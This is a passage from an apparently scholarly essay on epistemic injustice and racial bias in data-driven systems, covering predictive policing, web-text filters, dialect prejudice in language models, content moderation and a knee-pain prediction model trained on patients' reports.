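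These corrections depend on the share of stops that would not have happened if the person had been white. Police records contain almost no information about this, so Knox and colleagues took a value from earlier research, 32% for Black people. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later corrected a table of estimates that depend on this value. The claim that the records understate discrimination is therefore more secure than the exact figures.

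Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, propose a correction that compares relative risks:

true risk ratio = ratio in the records × (odds that a stopped person is Black ÷ odds that a person the police see is Black).

In the pedestrian example, the ratio in the records is 17.5/40, or about 0.44. The odds that a person is Black are 4 to 1 among those stopped and 1 to 1 among everyone the officers saw. Multiplying 17.5/40 by the ratio of these odds, 4, gives 1.75, the true ratio of 70 to 40.

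Estimated from the New York records alone, Black people's risk of police force was 1.29 times that of white people. After the correction, the ratio ranged from 13.6 to 32.3. The range is wide because no available source counts the people police see, so Zhao and colleagues had to use population and police-contact surveys instead. If officers spend most of their time in Black neighbourhoods, these surveys will understate how many Black people officers see, making the corrected ratio too high. The researchers call these data crude approximations, but think it highly implausible that unmeasured features of the encounters explain the whole difference.

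Other statisticians objected that the problem does not invalidate every study of police and court data. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) consider prosecutors who decide whether to charge people after reading the arresting officer's report. Even if the arrests were discriminatory, a researcher can still test whether prosecutors treat similar reports differently when the suspect is Black. The comparison works only if the researcher can see everything that influences the prosecutors and varies with race. For example, it would fail if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher lacked, and those statements were more common in white suspects' cases.

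The two groups of researchers are partly answering different questions. Suppose an officer disbelieves a Black suspect's truthful claim of self-defence and leaves it out of the report. A prosecutor who charges everyone whose report is similar adds no discrimination, and Gaebler's method could correctly find none. But the charge still results from the officer's disbelief, and a model trained to predict charges will learn from that charge. Knox and colleagues' doubts are stronger when the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, because the suspicion that leads to the stop can also lead to violence without appearing in the record.

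A police stop often begins with suspicion, before the person has said anything, so it may reflect a racial stereotype without being a testimonial injustice. The New York data are also old. A federal judge ruled the city's stop practices unconstitutional in 2013, and recorded stops fell from about 685,000 in 2011 to about 12,000 in 2016. A court-appointed monitor has since found that officers do not report every stop, so even some people who were stopped may be missing from the data.

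### When predictions affect the next records

If police use a model to decide where to patrol, its errors can affect the data it later learns from. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this using PredPol, a program that forecast where crimes would happen. They ran the program's published algorithm on drug-crime data from Oakland, California, because they did not have the predictions that police had actually used (The Markup, 2021). The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys found that people of all races used drugs at similar rates.

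Lum and Isaac compared the police data with estimates of where drug users lived. According to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), police had recorded drug crimes mainly in a few places, while the estimates suggested that drug use was much more widespread. In response to the objection that people may not use or buy drugs near home, HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* says that about 65% of the drug incidents involved possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near a person's home.

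The feedback does not depend on those estimates. Lum and Isaac also simulated officers finding additional crime wherever the program sent them, and the program recommended those places more and more often. Even data that represented crime accurately at the start would become unrepresentative.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show how past crime records can skew later patrols. An urn contains 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, which represent past crimes recorded in two neighbourhoods. Each morning the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the expected share of red balls stays at 60%, so new data do not correct the original imbalance. If crime is even slightly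 more common in the red neighbourhood, the share of red balls eventually approaches 100%, and nearly all patrols go to that neighbourhood.

Real police forces also learn about crime from the public, which weakens the loop because residents can report a burglary no matter where officers are patrolling. But credibility affects this source too, because residents who expect disbelief may not call, and if they do call, officers may not file a report.

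PredPol's founders answered with a study in Los Angeles. They found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This is a fair reply to the charge that the software made policing worse, but not to the charge of feedback, because analysts who rely on the same records can create the same loop. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. The urn model still applies to any system that learns mainly from what its own decisions uncover.

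### Text that filters remove

Language models learn from huge collections of text, mostly from the web. Developers use automated filters to remove pages that seem offensive or badly written. Some filters look for banned words. Others are models trained on examples that people have labelled, so they can learn those people's attitudes to a dialect.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. When human raters were told that a tweet was probably in the dialect, they were less likely to call it offensive. Some of the original labels therefore seem to record raters' misunderstanding of the speaker, much as the Philadelphia court reporters' transcripts did.

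Lists of banned words can have a similar effect. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that the word filter for C4, a large collection of web pages, had removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and about 6% of those classified as white-aligned English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas and colleagues (2025) found that African American English made up as little as 0.007% of the documents in 12 openly available collections. Most of the filters they tested were more likely to keep text in white mainstream English than text in African American English.

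Filters are only part of the explanation, since people often use African American English in speech or private messages that never reach a web page. Weakening the filters would not be enough, because Deas and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to generate and might reinforce stereotypes. The wrong done by filtering is closer to Dotson's testimonial quieting, in which hearers never treat the speaker as a source of knowledge, than to ordinary disbelief. A filter can discard what someone wrote without anyone considering whether it is true.

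### Checking the records against something else

When the records are all anyone has, an audit can even make a model look fairer as it becomes less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) demonstrates this with models that mark which parts of a picture belong to an object. The researchers started with correct labels and deliberately corrupted some of them. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% in a set of celebrity photographs, the performance gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the correct ones. The researchers call this the "biased ruler effect".

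Researchers can sometimes detect racial bias in records by adding an assumption about how the records were produced. One method compares traffic stops before and after sunset, on the assumption that officers can see a driver's race less easily in the dark. If the Black share of stopped drivers falls after sunset, race probably influenced the daytime stops, provided that the same mix of people drives at both times.

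Another method is to examine what happens after a decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study of judges' pretrial release decisions. Among defendants whom the judges were only just willing to release, police later rearrested Black defendants less often than white ones, which suggests that the judges had held Black defendants to a stricter standard. Arrest records are unreliable, but they can still be useful when the likely direction of their error is known. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference in behaviour is even larger than the recorded one.

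An independent measure allows a more direct check. In the migraine example, the insurer could send trained interviewers to a random sample of members. Suppose they find 60 people with migraine in each group, and 54 of those in group A but only 30 in group B already have a recorded diagnosis. The records then capture about 90% of cases in group A and about 50% in group B, so the 180 recorded cases in group A and the 100 in group B each imply a true total of about 200.

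This works only if the interviews do not miss the same people as the records. Suppose 20 of the undiagnosed people in group B refuse to talk because doctors have dismissed them before. The interviewers then find 40 people with migraine, 30 of whom have a diagnosis. The capture rate seems to be 75%, and the estimated total falls to 133. If the same prejudice affects both sources, or the same people avoid both, the records seem more complete than they are.

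Sometimes the independent measure already exists. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that linking insurance claims to clinical data before hospitals used the health-cost software would have revealed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that data on 1,024 patients were enough for a tool that compares possible labels to identify the least biased one. But the tool could do this only because the dataset included chronic conditions as well as costs. Those diagnoses are imperfect too, since a doctor has to make them. Blood pressure readings depend less on opinion, but they exist only for patients whose blood pressure someone measured.

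Researchers have measured speeding without relying on the police. Drivers for the ride service Lyft use a phone app that transmits their location and speed every ten seconds. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues used these data for 222,838 drivers in Florida. EurekAlert! reports that they matched the drivers to the state's records of speeding violations from 2017 to 2020. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to be cited than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) adds that the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove.

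An insurer with access only to the citations would have concluded that minority drivers sped more. The results may not hold for other drivers or states, as the Becker Friedman Institute notes. They also don't show that officers disbelieved anyone, since an officer can fine one speeding driver and let another go without doubting what either said.

A phone cannot record a migraine in this way. The best independent measure is a careful interview, so finding the cases that doctors dismissed requires asking the same patients again and being willing to believe them.

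## Whether an algorithm can commit epistemic injustice

A doctor who dismisses a patient's account of migraine may do the patient a testimonial injustice. An insurer's model trained on that doctor's records will reproduce the mistake, but whether the model itself wrongs anyone is less clear. In The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026), the computer scientist Hugues Bersini argues that AI is not racist, because being racist involves taking a position or having negative feelings towards foreigners, whereas AI "has neither feelings nor intentions". He adds that calling AI racist absolves the software developers, who are "the only ones truly responsible". A few months earlier, the director of Unia, Belgium's public anti-discrimination body, had said that AI can be racist.

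Bersini's objection is even stronger against a charge of testimonial injustice. Fricker's definition requires a hearer whose prejudice comes from an ethically bad feeling, and a model has no feelings. It also doesn't seem to be a hearer, since it only turns a row of inputs into a number.

### Whether a model can take a hearer's place

One reply accepts this and says that people commit the injustice, using the model as a tool. A landlord who buys screening software because it turns away Black tenants is as guilty as one who turns them away in person. But this reply works only if somebody is at fault, and often no one intended the result. Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, points out that developers often don't understand why their systems have acquired a prejudice, so the developers' biases cannot be the only cause.

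Another reply follows Elizabeth Anderson in treating the injustice as structural. If a segregated school system can deprive people of credibility without any hearer being prejudiced, so can a scoring program. This account easily covers models, but it explains little about what a model does to a speaker, since it would also cover a bus timetable that kept Black tenants from attending a housing inquiry.

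The boldest answer is that the system itself acts as a hearer. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, treats AI as an "interpretive agent" and states that AI systems commit testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. One of Lockwood's examples is recruitment software that ranked minority candidates below equally qualified rivals. That is discrimination, but it is testimonial injustice only if the software gave less weight to what those candidates said about themselves, which the ranking alone does not show.

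A more modest version of the claim doesn't need the machine to be an agent. Miragoli imagines Negasi, a young Black man from Ethiopia who applies for asylum in Germany. His story is true, but a fully automated procedure rejects it. Suppose that an officer used to rate the credibility of each statement out of ten, and that a model now does this. The model gives a statement 7 in standard English and 5 when the same facts appear in a dialect associated with Black speakers. An institution with the power to act on a truthful applicant's statement then believes it less than the evidence warrants because of a sign of race. If this was an injustice when the officer rated statements this way, it still seems to be one when the model does.

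Bersini could answer that a falling branch can injure someone as badly as a punch, but only the punch is an insult. Unlike a tree, though, the asylum office invited people to give an account of themselves and chose to weigh what they said with a model, so the office is the hearer. On Crawford's account of the wrong, people can reasonably reject a principle that lets hearers discount what speakers say because of their race, and an office can act on such a principle without anyone in it feeling hostile.

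"The algorithm committed an injustice" is best understood as shorthand for "an institution committed an injustice by using the algorithm." Bersini is right that responsibility stays with people, but those people include the office that decided to use the model and the official who relied on its rating, as well as the developers.

This understanding also limits the charge to cases where someone has told the institution something, the system's output helps determine how far the institution believes it, the institution believes it less than the evidence supports, and race or a sign of race explains the shortfall. Without such limits, the term can cover almost anything. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) lists the automation of testimonial prejudice as one source of epistemic injustice, alongside false statements by chatbots and the exclusion of the global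 South from AI governance.

### Judged by a score

The philosopher Gordon Hull argues that systems used in pretrial detention commit testimonial injustice because they predict an inaccurate and unjust proxy for what they are said to measure. For example, if a system counts missed court dates as flight, a woman who missed hers because her shift ran late gets the same label as a man who left the state. Hull makes the same argument about physiognomic AI, which is said to infer people's character from their appearance.

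Hull thinks that epistemic injustice explains such failures better than the more common focus on unfair procedures does. This is partly right. A tool could make errors equally often for Black and white defendants and still label people in both groups as likely to flee when they had only missed a bus. Comparing the groups would not reveal this problem, because the tool mislabels people in both.

The wrong label alone does not amount to disbelief, because the woman has not yet said anything to disbelieve. Her case becomes testimonial if she explains about the shift and the judge dismisses her explanation because the score is high. It becomes racial if judges dismiss Black defendants' explanations more often, or if the proxy is wrong about Black defendants more often, for example because fewer of them can take paid leave to attend court.

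Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, focus on conflicts between a person's account and a score. They argue that opaque systems diminish people as knowers by leaving them unable to understand a result well enough to correct it. For example, a prisoner may be unable to appeal against an automated parole decision, and an employee may be unable to find out how software evaluated their work.

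Something like this happened to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record of rehabilitation. A parole board refused to release him in 2016 after the COMPAS program scored him as high risk. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that Rodríguez found an incorrect answer on his assessment. He could not show how much the error mattered, because the company that made the program kept its weights secret.

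According to Symons and Alvarado, such a person is harmed even if they lose nothing else, and even if they gain. For example, a college might use software to place a student in an easier course, although she has told her tutor that she already knows the material. She may get better marks, but nobody took her word for what she knew. This harm is additional to those people usually complain about in biased algorithms, which concern who receives loans, jobs or freedom.

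People may also trust scores too much. Élise Degrave, a professor of digital law, told The Brussels Times that an algorithm can give discrimination "the appearance of scientific objectivity", so that people accept decisions they would have questioned from a human. The score then has a credibility excess. If it conflicts with what a prisoner says, that excess harms the prisoner, as his accusers' excess credibility harmed Tom Robinson at his trial.

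Symons and Alvarado put too much weight on opacity. Human juries do not have to explain their verdicts either. It matters most whether the person's account can change the result. A one-page table of points that anyone can read may override a prisoner's account as completely as an opaque score does, while an opaque score does less harm if the parole board can set it aside after listening to him.

Their argument also extends beyond race, from prisoners and oppressed racial minorities to anyone in a subordinate position, including university faculty. Rodríguez's complaint would be the same whatever his race. To claim racial injustice, he would need evidence that boards let the score prevail more often when the prisoner is Black or Hispanic, or that these prisoners' forms contain more errors.

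### Being unable to compare experiences

Rodríguez knew that a program had scored him, but many people don't know when they have been scored. Milano and Prunkl argue in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that this makes some injustices hard to discover. They contrast this with Carmita Wood's case. Wood came to understand her harassment after she spoke to Lin Farley, who had already discussed unwanted sexual advances with the students in her seminar. The women could find the pattern because they had a place to compare their experiences.

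Algorithmic profiling means inferring facts about people automatically from their personal data, for instance to decide which adverts they see. Suppose two equally qualified jobseekers, one Black and one white, each see twenty job adverts in a week. Two of the Black jobseeker's adverts are for well-paid posts, compared with eight of the white jobseeker's. Neither notices the difference, because neither has seen the other's adverts. Milano and Prunkl call this epistemic fragmentation, a state in which people have little or no access to information about one another's circumstances, including what each of them is shown. Drivers whom the police keep stopping can compare experiences because they remember being stopped. Adverts are harder to compare, because hardly anyone remembers the ones they saw and nobody can remember ones they were never shown.

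Milano and Prunkl cite a 2015 study which found that setting a user's gender to female on Google's advertising settings page led to fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. This inequality is ordinary discrimination, but they add that the same system can hide it from its victims. A woman who sees only her own screen cannot make the comparison across many profiles that allowed researchers to discover it.

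It is less clear that this is a hermeneutical injustice. Wood knew what had happened to her but lacked a concept for it, whereas the jobseeker has the concept of racial discrimination but lacks the facts. Milano and Prunkl anticipate this objection by including cases where people have a concept but cannot apply it, such as Aimee in the television series *Sex Education*, who is assaulted on a bus and struggles to see it as an assault. But Aimee, like Wood, knows what happened. The jobseeker is more like a police complaints board that understands racial profiling but has no figures on police stops. The jobseeker needs information about who sees which adverts, which a new concept would not supply.

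Fragmentation affects everyone who uses a personalised service, but race is relevant because the consequences are unequal. People who are treated well lose little by not finding out how others are treated. Milano and Prunkl therefore argue that the harm falls disproportionately on marginalised groups, though they also note that the internet has made it easier than ever for members of these groups to find each other.

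The effect also depends on the system. Degrave gives the example of fraud-detection software that an administration sets to prioritise a poor neighbourhood. Its residents face repeated checks without knowing why, which she calls "algorithmic harassment". They are less isolated than the jobseekers, because neighbours can ask each other about the checks.

Complaint figures cannot show how common hidden discrimination is. Unia opened 757 files on racial discrimination in 2025 but has received few complaints that explicitly concern algorithms. This could be because people can't see what algorithms are doing to them, or because algorithms seldom discriminate.

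Hull's further argument about hermeneutical injustice concerns race more directly. Systems that classify people, such as facial recognition, use categories that reflect and perpetuate racial stereotypes, and Hull thinks this is true almost regardless of how the categories were derived. For example, a program might sort faces into "Black", "white", "Asian" and "other". A woman of mixed ancestry whom it labels "other" knows who she is. Like the stalked man in *Enduring Love*, she has a problem only because an institution has no category that fits her.

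If people like her had no say in the categories, this fits hermeneutical marginalisation. How much it harms her depends on what the label is used for. The argument does not apply to all facial recognition. A phone that checks whether its owner is holding it compares measurements of two faces and needs no racial categories, although it may still make more mistakes with some groups than with others.

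### When a system handles common cases better

Miragoli attributes the problem to the way machine learning works. A program trained on examples learns most about patterns that occur often. Miragoli calls the result epistemic conformism, the tendency to treat as relevant only "information that is statistically dominant because it is statistically dominant". For example, a search for the meaning of a Beatles song returns better results than a search for the meaning of a song by the Italian singer Paolo Conte.

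The same tendency can do serious harm. Suppose an asylum office trains a program on 1,000 truthful accounts and 1,000 false ones. Among the truthful accounts, 950 describe a common route to Europe and 50 describe a rare one. If the program rejected all 50 of the rare-route accounts but judged every other account correctly, it would still be right in 97.5% of cases, and the office might think it worked very well.

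Miragoli describes two resulting injustices. Zetetic injustice, from the Greek for inquiring, is the unjust obstruction of someone's attempt to find something out. In Miragoli's example, a girl named Irina searches online to understand her feelings for other girls and finds mostly heterosexual perspectives and sexualised material. Testimonial spurning happens when people have a right to obtain something with their words and are unjustly prevented from doing so, as when the office rejects Negasi's true story. Miragoli also connects conformism with white ignorance, since a system that neglects minority perspectives can help keep a society ignorant of them.

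This adds a mechanism that works without a biased developer. But a group can be rare in the data without having suffered injustice, as with admirers of Paolo Conte, and a model may treat Black people worse because police records contain so much about them. Miragoli describes conformism as part of the design of these systems, but it is less inevitable than that implies. In the asylum example, the developers could count each truthful account of the rare route nineteen times during training, so that those accounts mattered as much as the common ones.

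Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, apply the idea of testimonial injustice to whole languages. They note that Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has very little presence on the platforms language models learn from, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence. They trace such gaps partly to colonial history. They argue that a model that handles Swahili less well than English in effect treats a Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable.

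The gap may well be unjust, but misunderstanding people is different from disbelieving them. A clerk who speaks poor Swahili may misunderstand a visitor without doubting the visitor's honesty or intelligence. The mistake leads to disbelief only if someone later blames the visitor for it, as a judge might after reading a faulty transcript. Until then it is a misunderstanding, even if an unjust history explains why some people are misunderstood more often than others.

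### The same words in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which understanding African American English did not prevent prejudice against it. The researchers adapted a technique from linguistics called the matched guise, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

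They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability that a model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the first version of a tweet and 1% after the second, the model would associate the first version's dialect with laziness, although the prompt never mentioned race. The team also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because job applicants' posts do not come in matching pairs. They tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

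The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other older models linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In a 1933 study, all three were among the five adjectives participants most often chose for Black Americans. When the prompt explicitly named African Americans, the answers were much more favorable, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

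Two common ways of improving models, making them larger and training them with human feedback, did not remove the difference. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but showed *more* covert prejudice against its speakers, so the prejudice did not come from poor comprehension. This also means that Miragoli's conformism cannot be the whole explanation. In training with human feedback, developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. The researchers compared GPT-3, which did not have this training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for openly named African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05. Those for speakers of the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could explain.

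The feedback itself may be part of the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, the programs that imitate human ratings during this training, often give lower scores to text in African American English.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime, with a single text by that person as the only evidence. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For people who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Further tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects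 or non-standard writing could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

These results fit part of the definition of testimonial injustice. A sign of race lowers the model's assessment of a speaker, and words like "ignorant" and "stupid" concern competence, which is one of the two parts of credibility. But the researchers never asked the model whether the speaker was telling the truth. A model that prefers conviction 62% of the time based on one tweet in standard English isn't weighing evidence in any useful sense. Hofmann and colleagues mention an experiment in which human listeners found a Black speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when the speaker gave an alibi in African American English rather than standard English. A similar experiment would be a better test of a model. A researcher could give it the same alibi in both dialects, with the same supporting evidence, and ask how likely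 the alibi was to be true.

Newer models still show the bias. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts written in both dialects. The differences below are averages across all 19.

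| Judgement | Change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 points | 18 of 19 |

The largest difference is probably the weakest evidence of prejudice, because "ain't" is informal by convention and someone can call it informal without thinking less of the writer. Speakers of the dialect might also have had less schooling on average because of unequal schools, so a small difference in the second row could be accurate. Yes-or-no answers can exaggerate small differences, since a model that shifts from 55% to 45% confidence may change every answer from yes to no. But an employer who relies on those answers to screen applicants will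 still reject them, however small the shift in confidence.

The judgements of intelligence and anger are harder to excuse, because the two versions of each text have the same meaning. Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by systematically applying documented features, so they may not read like natural writing, and 35 pairs is a small sample. But the results agree with those for thousands of real tweets.

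Törnberg also ran an experiment that changed only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly *more* hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice and test for, and have left the dialect bias largely untouched. Someone who checked a hiring tool only by swapping names would conclude that it was fair to Black applicants, or even favored them.

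Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, studied housing-related judgements and added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the two American dialects. They found bias related both to race and to the prestige of the variety. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that dialect bias grows when a model directly compares texts in different dialects, as a recruiter might compare two candidates. It also notes that nobody has yet traced the effect through a complete decision process with real users. The evidence that models carry the stereotype is therefore much stronger than the evidence of its effect on actual applicants or defendants.

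The gap between a model's answers about people identified as African American and its answers about speakers of African American English resembles the way a stereotype can influence people who sincerely reject it. Researchers could also test whether the bias resists counter-evidence, as prejudice does on Fricker's account, by stating in the prompt that both writers hold doctorates in physics. If the model still rated the dialect speaker as less intelligent, the dialect would be outweighing much better evidence of intelligence.

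Resistance to evidence is easier to find in institutions than in algorithms. An asylum office that adopted a language model in 2021 might have made an innocent mistake, since no one had yet published this kind of test. An office that adopts one now without checking how it treats dialects is ignoring published findings. That is close to the fault Fricker sees in Solomon once he has reached university.

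### Posts that recount racism

Automated moderation is a case where people are clearly telling others something. Some Black residents who experience racism in their neighbourhood describe it on local social media sites. Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, used millions of posts from such platforms to study how these accounts are treated. Posts that recount racism are usually unpleasant to read, so Lee compared them with posts about negative experiences unrelated to race. Algorithms and other users both censored the posts about racism more.

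In a study published in 2024, Lee and colleagues ran actual posts through five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, and all five disproportionately flagged accounts of racism as toxic. Human users also disproportionately flagged such posts for removal.

This silences people, but it does not fit Fricker's definition well. The algorithms did not need information about the speaker. A filter that read only the text would also have flagged the post if a white neighbour had described the same incident in the same words. Flagging a post also does not imply that it is false. Some of the flags probably occurred because the filters failed to distinguish using abusive language from reporting it. Someone who writes that a man in the park shouted a slur at her children may have to repeat the slur, and a crude filter reacts to the word. Developers could reduce such errors,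 since acts of racism and accounts of them differ in their language. The older filters that flagged too many tweets in African American English are a better example of bias against the speaker, because they reacted to the writer's dialect, whatever the subject.

White ignorance, as Annette Martín defines it, may better describe what happens to the posts about racism. Removing these posts keeps white neighbours from learning what happens on their own streets, without anyone judging the people who wrote them to be liars. The effect is similar to Chad ignoring Marisol's report of discrimination, except that a filter can block thousands of reports at once. To meet the whole definition, the removals would also have to be shown to help sustain racial inequality, for example because residents who never read such posts oppose measures against discrimination.

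The users who flagged posts might have been prejudiced or unwilling to hear about racism, or they might have thought the site's rules prohibited such posts. Lee and colleagues tested a reframed version of the guidelines and found that it reduced silencing among people across the political spectrum. A change of wording would probably not have worked so easily if stubborn prejudice were the cause, so at least some users seem to have been applying the rules as they understood them.

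The removals also affect onlookers. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed came to view the community and their place in it more negatively. The experiment did not measure whether they later kept quiet about racism themselves. If they did, that would be what Dotson calls testimonial smothering, and the moderation system would receive fewer such posts to flag.

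## Choosing labels and inputs when the records are unequal

Developers decide what a model learns to predict and what information it uses. Neither choice can undo a doctor's failure to believe a patient, but either can repeat an old error or partly correct it. Medicine offers some of the clearest examples because researchers can sometimes compare a record with what the patient reported or what later happened to them.

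### Training a model on patients' reports of pain

Doctors usually use an X-ray to judge how badly osteoarthritis has damaged a knee. They give the joint a Kellgren–Lawrence grade from 0 to 4, based on features such as how much the gap between the bones has narrowed. The grade's creators developed it in the 1950s among white British people. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Researchers have often concluded that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress.

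This conclusion depends on the grade being a good measure of the damage. Emma Pierson and colleagues questioned that in a 2021 study, which Grote and Keeling analyse in detail in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022). They used data on 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, about a sixth of them Black. Each knee had a score from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (none), based on the patient's answers about pain during activities such as straightening the knee. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays, with the pain score as the main label and the radiologists' findings as secondary ones. The network's only input was the X-ray, so it was not given the patient's race.

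They then tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than everyone else's. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, but among patients with the same score from the model, it was 6.1. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the model for 43%. The model also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education.

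Part of this improvement depended on having Black patients in the training data. When the researchers removed every Black patient and retrained the network, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients averaged 4.9 times as much.

Using patients' reported pain as the label gives their testimony weight, because training adjusts the network towards a patient's answer whenever its prediction differs. If the label were the radiologist's grade, training would adjust the network towards that grade instead. As a check on its methods, the team also trained a network to predict the grade, and that network explained 87% of the variation in grades. The network trained on pain explained only 16% of the variation in pain. Someone who compared those two figures might choose the network trained on grades, although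 it learned to copy a measure that misses most of the racial gap.

Surgery is another label that can seem more suitable than it is. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that models predicting surgery tended to score higher than models predicting symptoms or joint damage. But whether someone has an operation also depends on their access to care.

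The old grade's failure is closer to a missing concept than to a testimonial injustice, because the grade leaves out other things in the joint that may hurt, and a radiologist can assign it without hearing from the patient. The consequences can still be similar to those of testimonial injustice. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that made a knee eligible for replacement if the patient reported severe pain and the joint looked badly damaged. When they measured damage by the grade, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When they used the model instead and classed the same total number of knees as badly damaged, 22% qualified.

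Although the model was trained on thousands of patients' reports, it scores a new patient from the X-ray alone. Someone in severe pain whose X-ray gets a low score could find it harder to be believed than before, because the score is supposed to predict pain. The simulated rule reduces this danger by also using the patient's own report.

### Whether the pain is in the knee

Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, drew a strong conclusion in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021): "The pain is in the knee." He argued that otherwise even an AI system could not have found it in the X-rays.

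Grote and Keeling are more cautious because the study offers no causal explanation. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. Grote and Keeling warn that if the racial gap comes from stress or physically demanding work, more surgery could do more harm than good, since the pain would probably return.

A network can also predict something from an X-ray without detecting its cause. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* describes models that used the same collection of X-rays to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models picked up differences between clinics and X-ray machines. If patients at one clinic were poorer and in more pain, a network could predict pain by recognising the clinic.

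Pierson and colleagues had tested for this by training the network on patients from four of the five clinics and testing it on the fifth, repeating the process for each clinic. On average, the network still accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. A shortcut that worked only at particular clinics could not have produced that result. The network also predicted pain among patients of the same race, income group and education, so it was not just inferring who was Black or poor.

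The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Leskovec's. X-rays contain information about pain that the grade misses, and this information accounts for part of the racial gap, but less than half.

Later research has not settled the matter. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) also predicted patients' reported pain from X-rays, using a model that explained 14% of the variation. It identified more than half of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. But it was only modestly able to separate more painful knees from less painful ones, and the X-rays came from the same collection, so this was not an independent test.

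*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used different patients, from a large US health system. A computer sorted 20,030 people into three groups by their X-ray grades, pain and other illnesses. Black people made up 54% of the group whose pain was out of proportion to the visible damage, but only 29% of the group with the most damage. Patients in the group with disproportionate pain later had knee replacements at a lower rate, even after the researchers adjusted for grade and pain. The study confirms that the mismatch exists elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a better reading of the X-ray would explain it.

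Grote and Keeling call for trials in clinics. For example, researchers could give the model's scores to a randomly chosen half of surgeons, then compare pain a year after treatment between all of those surgeons' patients and all of the other surgeons' patients.

### A family history that nobody recorded

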